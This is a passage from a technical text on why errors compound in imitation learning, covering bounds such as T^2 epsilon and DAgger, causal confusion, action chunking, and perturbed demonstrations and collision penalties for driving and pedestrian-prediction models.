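Real models do learn to copy. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to stop at yellow lights. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so a model that receives its own last action as input learns to repeat it. If it brakes once by mistake, that leads it to brake again. Spencer and colleagues blame covariate shift for such failures. They reject other researchers' explanation, that the model confuses correlation with cause, because the model could observe all the relevant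 variables in the test problems they examined. The shift is made worse by reliance on an input that predicts the expert's action well but changes as soon as the model acts for itself. For a pedestrian predictor, recent velocity could easily be such an input.

### What a mistake costs if the expert takes over

The bound improves if the model is accurate in the states it reaches itself. In Theorem 2.2, $\epsilon$ is the error rate averaged over $d_\pi$ instead of $d_{\pi^*}$, and

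$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards for the rest of the episode.

The proof compares a series of drivers, where driver $k$ lets the model act for the first $k$ steps and the expert for the rest. Driver 0 is therefore the expert alone, and driver $T$ is the model alone. The model controls both driver $k-1$ and driver $k$ before step $k$, so both reach that step in a state from the model's own distribution. They differ only in who acts at step $k$. If the model's action matches the expert's there, the two drivers perform equally well. If it doesn't, driver $k$ does at most $u$ worse. The probabilities of a mismatch add up to $T\epsilon$ over all the steps, so the model does at most $uT\epsilon$ worse than the expert.

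If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1, because the expert never disagrees with itself after taking over. A side predictor with a 1% error rate on its own inputs would make 0.8 mistakes over 80 steps instead of 20.4, though it would need more input than its last output to achieve that error rate. If the cost measures something physical, such as being out of lane, $u$ depends on how quickly the expert can recover. If the expert can bring the car back within 5 steps, $u$ is about 5, and the bound is 4 for the same 80 steps and 1% error rate.

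A collision makes $u$ large because the expert can't undo it. A car travelling at 10 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second squared, needs 8.3 metres to stop. The model makes ten decisions a second and, at one of them, fails to brake. If this happens 20 metres from the obstacle, the expert takes over at 19 metres and stops easily. If it happens at 9 metres, where braking would still have worked, the expert takes over at 8 metres and hits the obstacle. Both cases involve the same mistake and the same imitation loss.

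If every step after the crash has a cost of 1, $u$ is close to $T$, and Theorem 2.2 again gives roughly $T^2\epsilon$. If the crash is counted only once, as in a collision rate, $u$ is at most 1, but so is the total cost of an episode. Because $u$ is a maximum over all the states the model can reach, one state of this kind is enough to weaken the bound, however rarely the model reaches it.

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is designed to achieve this low error on the model's own states. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the performance gap between learner and expert still grows quadratically with $T$, even if the learner can query the expert in every state it visits. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $N$ episodes, for any learner there is a problem where the expected gap is at least proportional to $|\mathcal{S}|T^2/N$. This is consistent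 with the result of Ross and colleagues, because in the hard problem a wrong action leaves the learner in a bad state for the rest of the episode, so $u$ is of the order of $T$.

### States that the recordings don't contain

Feedback explains how a model leaves the states the expert visits, but not why it then acts badly. A robot that had learned to keep away from people at any distance would back off from someone 30 centimetres away, even if its own errors had brought it that close. The rest of the explanation depends on a distribution's support, the set of states to which it gives nonzero probability.

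Suppose a robot's recordings contain no gap between bodies of less than 60 centimetres. Model A turns away from people, more sharply the closer they are. Model B does exactly the same down to 60 centimetres, and at shorter distances it steers straight at them. Both models have the same loss on every recorded example, and therefore the same training error and held-out error:

$$\pi_A(s)=\pi_B(s)\ \text{ wherever } d_{\pi^*}(s)>0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi_A)] = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi_B)]$$

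The equality holds for the whole distribution, not just one sample, so even unlimited recordings of the same kind would leave the two models tied. The trained network's behaviour at 30 centimetres depends on its architecture, random starting values and training details.

A reasonable network could learn something almost as dangerous as model B, which nobody would design. When two people pass each other 70 centimetres apart, they have usually finished their sidestep and are walking straight ahead. A network that extends this pattern smoothly to 30 centimetres will predict that they walk straight ahead there too.

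*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same problem in computer vision, medical imaging and language processing. Training can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use. The paper distinguishes this failure from those caused by a mismatch between training and use.

The expert's behaviour need not define the right answer at 30 centimetres. Luo, Xu and Ma (2019) explain why in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*. An expert who never gets that close would perform equally well whatever they would have done there, so good performance is compatible with any behaviour in such states. A model in an unvisited state may also lack information about where its actions lead. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via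 Replay Estimation* (2022) describes a hard problem in which a learner that has only recordings can do no better than guess in these states, which makes it right half the time when there are two possible actions.

Collecting more demonstrations helps with states that experts rarely visit, but not with states they never visit. In the bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, the amount by which the learner does worse than the expert shrinks as the number of demonstrations $N$ grows, because the expert occasionally visits the relevant states and a larger dataset includes more of those visits. If competent walkers come within 40 centimetres of a stranger once in 10,000 encounters, a large enough dataset will contain some examples of how they get out of it, but if they never come that close, it will contain none. *WOD-E2E*'s search of driving logs suggests that many dangerous states do occur, but too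 rarely to collect in quantity.

Gaps in the training data can also cause a collision without any feedback. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, the first input that shows the child may already lie outside the recordings, regardless of the model's earlier outputs. One can tell the two causes apart by starting the model in close-range states that it didn't create and checking its first prediction. If that prediction is already bad, the model lacks the right response, and feedback is only one of the ways it can reach states where it fails. If the first prediction is good but the rollouts still fail, accumulated error is the more likely explanation.

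Models that output a whole path at once have a similar problem, even in familiar scenes. Each recording shows one good path but not which nearby paths would lead to a collision. No model fits the recordings exactly, and the usual losses don't depend on the direction of the error. *ReWorld* (2026), a paper on driving models, observes that standard imitation gives little guidance for choosing between nearby paths. The same problem led Zhang and colleagues to search for failing paths close to the expert's.

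### Knowing that a state is bad and knowing how to leave it

Liu and colleagues attribute the collisions of pedestrian predictors to the combination of feedback and a lack of dangerous examples. The available remedies supply one of two kinds of information. Labelled recovery examples pair an off-course state with the movement that leads back on course. Negative examples, collision penalties and low rewards mark a state or path as bad without giving the right movement.

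Labelled recovery addresses feedback most directly when the off-course states come from the model's own rollouts, because the model then trains on a distribution close to $d_\pi$. It also supplies missing answers, but only for the states the model reached. The labels can come from an expert who answers queries or, as in the work of Yadav and colleagues, from the recorded future that the drifting prediction should have matched.

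Developers can also choose the off-course states in advance. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, Park and Lee (2026) shift a robot arm's recorded position and require only the later part of its planned path to match the demonstration, so the earlier part can steer back. The training data then covers more states without new recordings. This helps with feedback only to the extent that the chosen shifts resemble the errors the model makes.

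Such labels are hard to get for pedestrians, because nobody can ask a person in an old video what they would have done 30 centimetres from a stranger. Liu and colleagues object to interactive data collection for this reason, since researchers can hardly stage interventions in human crowds on a large scale. Information about what is bad is easy to get, because two bodies can't occupy the same spot and the recorded positions show which spots are taken. This information can break the tie between model A and model B in favour of A. But it doesn't by itself bring the training inputs closer to those of a rollout, so a model trained only on recorded histories will still receive unfamiliar ones in use.

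Nor does a warning tell the model what to do. A robot that recognises "30 centimetres from a person" as bad still has to choose between stopping, backing away and turning left or right, and one of these may take it into somebody else. Luo, Xu and Ma set out what it takes to turn the warning into an action. They train a function $V$ that gives every state a value, highest in demonstrated states and lower with distance from them. They also train a model $M$ of the dynamics, which predicts the state that follows from action $a$ in state $s$. The robot then considers actions close to the one that behaviour cloning suggests, $\pi_{BC}(s)$, and takes the one with the best predicted result:

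$$\pi(s) = \underset{a\,:\;\lVert a-\pi_{BC}(s)\rVert\le\zeta}{\arg\max}\; V\big(M(s,a)\big)$$

where $\zeta$ limits how far it may depart from the cloned action. Without $M$, the robot would know that its present state has a low value but not which action leads to a better one.

Their guarantee also requires that small errors can be corrected. From any state slightly off the demonstrated ones, some action close to the expert's must reduce the distance to a fixed fraction of its previous value. If that fraction is 0.8, a robot that starts 50 centimetres off course can be about 16 centimetres off after five steps. The assumption fails for a robot that has fallen off a cliff, their example of an unrecoverable state.

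The car travelling at 10 metres a second, 8 metres from an obstacle, is in the same situation. An expert's label there is of little use, because the expert would crash too. Marking the state as bad can still help, but only if training connects that mark to the decision a tenth of a second earlier, when the car was 9 metres away and could still have stopped.

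## When small errors grow and when they do not

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound describes the worst-case effect of feedback, and many cloned models do much better. Researchers disagree about how often real tasks resemble the worst case. Since 2024 they have proved that the performance lost to imitation errors need not grow with the horizon, and also that it can grow exponentially, much faster than $T^2$. These results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about the model, the data and the system it controls.

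### Drift over twelve steps

Suppose a predictor makes a sideways error of 5 centimetres at every step, always towards the same side. Let $e_t$ be its distance in metres from the expert's path after $t$ steps. Each step also multiplies the existing offset by some factor $a$:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + 0.05, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

The factor $a$ depends on both how the body moves by itself and how the model responds to being off course. If the model corrects a fifth of the offset at each step, $a$ is 0.8. If it makes no correction, $a$ is 1. If it predicts from a drift to the right that the person wants to go right, and adds a tenth of the offset at each step, $a$ is 1.1.

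| $a$ | Offset after 12 steps | Offset after 80 steps | Steps until the offset reaches 1 m | The same, with half the error per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.23 m | 0.25 m | never | never |
| 1 | 0.60 m | 4 m | 20 | 40 |
| 1.1 | 1.07 m | about 1,000 m | 12 | 17 |

The formula stops being realistic long before step 80, as the kilometre figure shows. If the gap to the next person is 1 metre, only the model with $a = 1.1$ builds up that much error within a typical pedestrian forecast. Halving the error per step doubles the time to a collision when $a$ is 1, but adds only five steps when $a$ is 1.1.

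It is pessimistic to assume that every error falls on the same side. If each error falls left or right at random, the typical offset after 12 steps is 8, 17 and 32 centimetres for the three values of $a$. A trained model tends to repeat its errors in similar scenes, so the actual offset is usually between the random and same-side cases.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes how errors grow in models that predict the next state. If each step multiplies the difference between two states by at most $L$, and $L$ is greater than 1, an error of $\epsilon$ per step can grow to roughly $\epsilon L^T/(L-1)$ after $T$ steps.

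Recordings may contain very little information about $a$, because the offset is zero on the expert's own path. The theoretical dispute is largely about when training on expert data is enough to prevent harmful error growth.

### When the horizon doesn't matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved the most encouraging result. They study cloning with log loss, which is the negative log-likelihood that many motion predictors already use. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of an episode, $R$ the largest total cost an episode can have, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate models and $n$ the number of recorded trajectories. If the expert is deterministic and is one of the candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained model $\hat\pi$ satisfies

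$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon $T$ doesn't appear explicitly in the bound. If the cost is 1 for an episode with a collision and 0 otherwise, $R$ is 1 and the bound doesn't grow with episode length. If every step can cost up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$, as DAgger's does when the expert can recover from mistakes.

The proof treats a whole trajectory as one example. As in the proof of the $T^2\epsilon$ bound, the model and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the share of the model's rollouts that contain a disagreement equals the share of the expert's trajectories that contain one. Recordings are therefore enough to estimate how often the model disagrees with the expert in its own rollouts. The model does as well as the expert in an episode without a disagreement, and worse by at most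 $R$ in any other. Log loss suits this argument because its sum over a trajectory measures the probability that the model gives to the expert's entire sequence of actions.

For example, suppose training chooses among 1,000 deterministic models, one of which is the expert, and the chosen model reproduces 1,000 recorded trajectories exactly. A standard calculation then shows, with 95% confidence, that this model makes a mistake in at most about 1% of new trajectories, however long they are. The older analysis started from an average error rate per step. A 1% rate could mean that 1% of trajectories are wrong at every step, or that more than half of 80-step trajectories contain a mistake.

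Each of the assumptions matters:

- **The expert is among the candidates.** If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert in some share of steps, that share comes back into the bound multiplied by $RT$. Foster and colleagues note that this is unavoidable in general for cloning that simply counts mistakes. Log loss keeps its guarantee only if some candidate is close to the expert in a stricter sense.
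- **The steps share parameters.** With a separate model for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$, and quadratic growth returns when every step has a cost. Most motion predictors use one network for all steps, so they meet this condition.
- **The expert is deterministic.** If the expert acts at random, the error generally shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. With a cost at every step, the number of trajectories needed can then grow with $T^2$. Pedestrians, who may pass a stranger on either side, look random to a predictor.

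Under these assumptions, querying the expert during training can't improve the worst-case dependence on the horizon either, but it can still help in other ways. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but its correction at the second step is easy. DAgger learns the correction from a few episodes, while cloning has to learn the first action.

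Foster and colleagues trained models to copy a simulated walking figure, Walker2d, and a program that plays the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. The gap between model and expert hardly changed with the horizon on Walker2d and shrank slightly on BeamRider. It grew slightly in a third task, closer to collision avoidance, in which a car moved forward one row at a time and changed lanes to avoid obstacles. It grew clearly in a fourth, which involved closing brackets in the right order. They attribute both increases to the expert's behaviour becoming more complex as the task gets longer.

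Every model in these tests had the same architecture as its expert, so the expert was by design among the candidates the model could learn. The tests support the theorem under its assumptions, but they don't show how often real recordings meet those assumptions.

### Why continuous movement is harder

Like the $T^2\epsilon$ bound, this result depends on exact agreement, which a model that outputs coordinates never achieves. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with a curve whose slope is never more than 1. A learner that sees $n$ points on the curve, without noise, can predict the rest to within about $1/n$ but still gets almost every value slightly wrong. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can also grow.

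Their main theorem shows how fast such errors can grow even in a system that looks harmless. They call a system stable if the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, and they require this both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The learner must produce a smooth model that looks only at the current state and is either deterministic or adds the same random noise everywhere, such as a Gaussian of fixed width. For any such learner, there is a task where its expected extra cost is at least proportional to

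$$\min\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\; \text{a fixed cap}\}$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is, up to a constant, an error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own data. The factor $1.05^T$ is only 1.8 for 12 steps but about 50 for 80. The result covers every method that learns from recordings alone, including reinforcement learning on recorded data.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. Similarly, a car going forwards and a car reversing with a trailer need opposite steering to correct the same drift, and a recording in which everything stays perfectly straight doesn't show which one it is. In the proof, the position has two coordinates, and near the target the recordings show movement along only one of them. With one choice of the constants, the expert in system 1 responds to an offset $x$ in the other coordinate by moving $-1.4x$, and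 the expert in system 2 by moving $+0.9x$. If the model responds with $kx$, the next offset is

$$(1.4 + k)\,x \ \text{ in system 1}, \qquad (k - 0.9)\,x \ \text{ in system 2}$$

The offset shrinks in system 1 only if $k$ is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system 2 only if $k$ is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value works for both. The best compromise, $k = -0.25$, still makes the offset grow by 15% at every step in either system.

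Applying no control would be safe, because the interaction between the two coordinates would make the offset die out. The expert's recorded actions cancel part of this interaction, so a model that copies them removes what kept the system stable. The initial offset comes from another region, where the expert's actions follow a curve that the model can only approximate.

Simchowitz and colleagues also built the system and trained models on it. During training, the held-out loss of ordinary cloning fell while its error in rollouts rose. Random actions did better than any of the trained models because the system settled down by itself. The result is harsher for systems that are unstable without control, where the growth factor can be $2^T$, again up to a cap. This holds for any method that uses only recordings, even if the model is not smooth or uses history.

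These are worst cases, and errors did not grow this way in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. The proof for stable systems also requires that the learner doesn't know how the system responds. In a recurrent pedestrian forecast, the developer knows exactly how a prediction becomes the next input, and can test whether an offset shrinks before using the model. The theorem is therefore more worrying for robots and cars, which must deal with a vehicle's response and other people's reactions.

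Two papers from 2026 find exponential error growth in other settings. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* proves that when noise sometimes corrupts the expert's actions, the worst-case error of any method trained only on recordings grows exponentially with the horizon. If noise corrupts 5% of actions independently, fewer than 2% of 80-step recordings contain no corrupted actions. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* finds that errors in controlling a hot ionised gas can grow exponentially under cloning, but only polynomially if the model imitates the expert well in the states that the model itself reaches.

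### Recordings with some spread

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works if the expert's data is spread out enough and the expert can bring the system back from small disturbances. The data is spread out enough if, at each step after the first, the recorded states have a smooth probability density around the expert's usual path. If the imitation error starts small enough, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only linearly with the horizon.

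The lateral example shows why spread in the training data helps. Suppose the expert corrects a fifth of any offset, so $a$ is 0.8, while a poorly trained model adds a tenth, so $a$ is 1.1. Their responses then differ by 30% of the offset. If the recorded walkers are typically 20 centimetres off the centre of their path, the model's predictions are typically wrong by 6 centimetres, and training will penalise that. If the walkers stay within a centimetre of the centre, the difference is at most 3 millimetres, which is hard to distinguish from the other errors.

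*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that small random disturbances to the expert's actions can create the necessary spread, even in systems that are unstable without control. Neither guarantee covers states far from the recordings. For example, if the recorded paths stay a metre apart, a spread of 20 centimetres around them contains no example of two people about to collide.

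### Replanning less often

Robots often execute several predicted actions before they observe the scene again, which is called action chunking. The number of actions in a chunk sets the replanning period. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback and the model's planned behaviour would be stable in some system, not necessarily the real one. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe stability and smoothness.

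Suppose an offset shrinks by 10% per step when nothing reacts to it, but may double each time the model observes the scene and replans. Replanning at every step can multiply the offset by as much as $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ per step. If the model replans only every seven steps, the offset is multiplied by at most $2 \times 0.9^7$, or about 0.96, over each seven-step chunk, so it no longer grows from chunk to chunk.

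In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. Training the model to predict further ahead made much less difference. A low-level controller moved the arm towards each commanded position, which made the arm stable between observations. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

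*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) questions the usual explanation that chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions. It proves that a model that chooses its actions from an earlier state instead of the current one gets exactly the same reduction in compounding error. On this account, chunking helps because it predicts actions from a past state that the latest errors haven't affected.

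Stability can't be assumed either. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduced errors at individual states and tracked them with and without replanning. Few states were clearly stable. Where the growth rate could be determined, errors often grew, and the rate depended strongly on the state and the length of the measurement.

This could explain part of the sharp drop in realism when Waymo's Wayformer replanned ten times a second instead of twice. But a car doesn't return to its lane by itself. At 10 metres a second, a heading error of one degree moves it 35 centimetres sideways in two seconds. A controller that tracks the planned path can correct deviations from the plan, but not errors in the plan. Replanning less often also delays the response when a pedestrian changes direction, so it is at best a partial remedy for collisions.

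### Easy, hard and in between

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation tasks by whether the model can represent the expert and whether the expert visits the states that the model will reach. In their easy regime, the model can represent the expert exactly, so with enough data its error falls to zero and cannot compound. In the hard regime, the model can't represent the expert, and it reaches states that the expert never visits. They consider $T^2\epsilon$ growth inevitable in the hard regime without further access to the expert.

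Between these lies what they call the Goldilocks regime. The model still can't represent the expert, but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the model and the expert visit any state:

$$C = \max_s \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi^*}(s)}, \qquad J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(TCu\epsilon,\; T^2\epsilon)$$

where $u$ is again the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. An error in a state that the model visits $C$ times as often as the expert does counts $C$ times as much, so an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the expert's states becomes at most $C\epsilon$ on the model's own. Suppose a robot spends 2% of its time within half a metre of somebody and the expert spends 0.1%, a ratio of 20. If no state has a higher ratio and $u$ is 1, a 1% error rate over 80 steps gives a bound of 16 instead of 64. If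 the expert never comes that close, $C$ is infinite and only the quadratic bound is left.

With a simulator, developers can do better in this regime without collecting more data from the expert. They run the model to find the states it visits more often than the expert does, then give the expert's examples from those states more weight in training. If they accurately estimate the ratio of the model's visits to the expert's for each state, the factor $C$ disappears from the bound.

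Spencer and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks are in the easy regime. With 25 expert trajectories, cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d against the expert's 5,496, and came close to the expert on most other tasks. This weakens the evidence from Foster and colleagues, because Walker2d leaves little room for errors to compound.

Predicting pedestrians near a collision looks much more like the hard regime. A predictor that receives only positions has no direct information about where people are looking or intend to go, so it can't represent their behaviour exactly. People also almost never enter the dangerous states. Lane-keeping in an ordinary car may be closer to the Goldilocks regime, since human drivers constantly make and correct small deviations.

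### Models that copy their last action

A separate dispute concerns the car that keeps braking because it has just braked. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a version in which a camera also shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model can fit the recordings by braking when the light is on. But the light is an effect of braking, not its cause, so on the road the model won't start braking for a pedestrian. A model drives better with the dashboard hidden, even though it has less information.

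One study added the previous action to the models' inputs on several standard tasks. The models then needed many more demonstrations to do as well as before, or never did as well. In the Atari game Pong, the extra input lowered the held-out loss but also lowered the game score. The study also cites another group's experiment with a car in a realistic video game. Giving the model its own past positions improved the held-out measure from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better), but the average number of collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

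As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network to work with any subset of the inputs. They then look for the subset that contains only true causes. To do this, they either ask the expert about states where the network's outputs differ between subsets, or run the network with different subsets and compare the rewards.

Spencer and colleagues call this covariate shift instead, because the model's inputs in these tests included every cause of the expert's actions. Cloning would therefore learn the right behaviour with unlimited data from every state. They blame limited data and models that can't represent the expert, and report that cloning did reasonably well when they repeated such experiments with better optimisation and other model classes. They also concede that a hidden cause would make cloning fail even with unlimited data.

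On real roads, drivers are likely to react to things that are missing from the model's inputs. Suppose a driver brakes because a child looks about to run, and the inputs don't show the child's face. In the recordings, the driver's recent braking is evidence of danger, and any accurate model will use it. In closed loop, the model's own braking is not evidence of danger, and training on more recordings doesn't change that. De Haan and colleagues' explanation fits this case better. Spencer and colleagues' explanation fits when the cause is visible but the model relies on past braking because that is easier to learn. In that case, broader data should help.

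A pedestrian predictor can copy the pedestrian's recent velocity in the same way. If the model mistakenly predicts one 5-centimetre sidestep and then repeats it at every later step, the predicted path is 60 centimetres off course after 12 steps. Without copying, it would take twelve separate errors of this kind to drift as far.

### What to check in a particular model

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends diagnosing imitation failures by checking data coverage, the lengths of the history and action chunks, training choices, and the shift between training and use.

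To check capacity, the tester can train larger models on more data and see whether the error on recordings keeps falling. With human recordings, the error will level off above zero even for a perfect model, because people don't always do the same thing in the same situation. A cleaner test replaces the people with a deterministic program that avoids collisions using only the inputs available to the model. If a large model trained on plenty of the program's trajectories still can't copy it, the architecture or the training is probably at fault. The choice of loss also affects how far to trust the held-out error. On Walker2d, Foster and colleagues found that held-out log loss tracked the reward in rollouts closely, whereas some models trained with squared error had nearly equal held-out losses but very different rewards.

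The histograms of distance to the nearest person give a first estimate of $C$. In each interval, the tester divides the model's share of steps by the expert's. The true $C$ can only be higher, because each interval averages over many situations. If the model often enters an interval where the expert's histogram is empty, more recordings of the same kind probably won't fix the problem.

Measuring stability requires two rollouts from the same scene, one with the agent moved 10 centimetres to the side. If the rollouts are 5 centimetres apart after three steps, $a$ is about 0.8. If they are 13 centimetres apart, it is about 1.1. The test needs many scenes and several directions, since a model can be stable on an open pavement and unstable in a doorway. Both rollouts may converge on the same wall, so a low $a$ doesn't prove the path is safe.

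For a robot, the test should include the controller that will execute the predictions. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses a common type of controller that pulls the robot towards a target position and damps its speed. In the standard case it considers, stiffer settings make position errors larger and more damping makes them smaller. Choosing settings by held-out loss alone can therefore give the wrong ones.

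A tester can check whether a model copies its past actions by retraining it with the history shortened or partly hidden, then comparing its held-out error and closed-loop collision rate with the original model's. If the error rises but collisions fall, the original model relied too much on the history. Hiding all motion isn't practical for pedestrians, since a single position doesn't show which way somebody is walking. A quicker test, which needs no retraining, is to edit a recorded scene so that the car has just braked on an empty road and check whether the model keeps braking.

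## Perturbed demonstrations and collision penalties

Developers can counter drift without collecting new expert data by moving the recorded agent off course and training the model to return, or by adding a loss term that penalises predicted paths that hit something. Neither method is new, and both are still used.

### Teaching the way back

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes how NVIDIA engineers trained PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images, to recover from mistakes. They put three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras recorded roughly what the centre camera would have recorded if the car had been further to that side, and software produced other shifts and rotations by warping the images. The engineers gave each altered image a new steering label that would bring the car back to the right position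 and heading within two seconds.

The warping treats everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorts cars, poles and trees, especially with larger shifts, but Bojarski and colleagues found that the distortion did little harm in training. On a typical drive the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. They don't compare this with a system trained without the altered images, but *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a look back at the project, reports that experiments confirmed the images' benefit.

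Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, disturbed the expert instead of the recording. While a person controls a robot, software adds random noise to the commands. The person has to correct the resulting errors, so the recording contains real recoveries. This requires new demonstrations, which rules it out for old videos of pedestrians, but it comes with a useful principle for choosing the noise, which is that it should resemble the trained model's own errors. With $\pi(s_t)$ for the model's action and $\pi^*(s_t)$ for the expert's, the estimated covariance of the noise is

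$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\!\top}$$

If the model makes large steering errors and small speed errors, most of the noise goes into the steering. Laskey and colleagues then scale $\hat\Sigma$ up, because they expect the model to make larger errors when it acts on its own than on the expert's states. In their test, four people taught a robot to push household objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. The robot succeeded in 49% of trials after ordinary cloning and in 79% with three times the estimated covariance. With six times the covariance it succeeded in 72%, perhaps because that much noise made it hard for people to demonstrate well.

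Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, returned to altering recordings. Their model, built at Waymo, receives a top-down drawing of the road and traffic, which software can redraw from any position without distortion. They take a recorded trajectory and keep its start and end, but shift the car's current position, in the middle, by up to half a metre along each axis and turn the car by up to 60 degrees. They then fit a smooth curve through the three points. The first half of the curve shows the car leaving its lane, and the model learns to predict the second half, which leads back. Perturbed examples count a tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the model doesn't learn to drive erratically.

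### How far to shift

According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), a model learns to recover from errors as large as the shifts it trained on. The paper used shifts of up to 1 metre and 5 degrees. Bojarski and colleagues drew their shifts from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation they had measured in human drivers.

The shifts don't have to be as large as the original model's drift. In the earlier example of steady sideways errors, a model that made no corrections drifted 60 centimetres in 12 steps, but one that corrected a fifth of its offset at each step never drifted more than 25 centimetres. Shifts of up to 30 centimetres would cover that and leave a small margin for sudden disturbances. Rollouts of the retrained model show whether the range was large enough.

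Shifting a single position can produce physically implausible motion. Suppose a developer moves a pedestrian's last observed position 30 centimetres sideways and leaves the other seven unchanged. With steps of 0.4 seconds, this adds a sideways speed of 0.75 metres a second in the final step. The model may learn to return to the original path when its input contains such a jump, which won't help in a rollout, where drift builds up gradually. Spreading the shift evenly over the whole history reduces the added speed to 11 centimetres a second. The problem is worse for cars recorded ten times a second, where a half-metre jump implies a sideways speed of 5 metres a second.

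The return to the original path can also be physically impossible. A standard smooth return over a sideways distance $d$ in time $\tau$, starting and ending with no sideways speed or acceleration, has a peak sideways acceleration of about $5.8\,d/\tau^2$. Returning 1 metre in 2 seconds requires a gentle 1.4 metres per second squared, but returning in 1 second requires 5.8, which is an emergency swerve. Bansal and colleagues discard perturbed paths that bend too sharply. Limiting curvature alone isn't quite enough, because sideways acceleration also rises with the square of the speed. An ordinary car can easily take a bend with a 20-metre radius at 5 metres per second, but cannot take it at 20 metres per second.

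*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* keeps its labels in the centre of the lane, even when the camera is a metre to one side, and adds no recovery path. A car couldn't follow these labels exactly, but the steering controller turns them into a gradual return. A recurrent pedestrian predictor feeds each predicted position straight into its next input, with no controller in between, so its labels need to be paths a person could walk.

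### Perturbed data today

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving model, adapted from the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, that came third in NVIDIA's 2026 closed-loop challenge. The training data include 103,000 frames of human driving. For 70,000 of these, the data also include a view from a perturbed position, up to a metre to the side and a few degrees off in heading, with the human's path still as the target. The model scored 0.907 out of 1 on 433 simulated test scenes. Leaving the perturbed samples out of the final training lowered the score by 0.063 (95% interval 0.034 to 0.091), even though the training still used states from the model's own rollouts. Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the perturbed samples help because they surround every recorded frame, whereas rollouts contain only the states that an earlier version of the model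 reached.

In the turning study, adding recovery data to a model that had already trained on its own driving brought no such benefit. But adding one component is a different test from removing another, and more perturbed data may help little once the training covers the common deviations.

Even small offsets in the demonstrations may help a lot on an empty road. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, cloned a simulator's autopilot from 3.3 hours of driving. Each recording started with the car up to 25 centimetres to the side and 3 degrees off in heading, and the autopilot drove on from there, so the recordings contain the autopilot's own corrections. The cloned model drove for hours without a collision, but there was no other traffic. Kieto also saw it recover from large deviations but did not measure how reliably it did so.

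### Putting a price on collisions

Perturbation trains the model to return to a good path, but the imitation loss still doesn't distinguish an error towards a neighbour from one away from it. A collision penalty does. A simple version is a hinge, which is zero beyond some distance $D$ and grows steadily below it:

$$L_{\text{col}} = \sum_{t}\sum_{j}\max\!\big(0,\; D-\lVert \hat{s}_t - s^{\,j}_t\rVert\big)$$

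Here $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$, and $s^{\,j}_t$ is neighbour $j$'s recorded position at that step. Training minimises the imitation loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{col}}$, where $\lambda$ weights the penalty.

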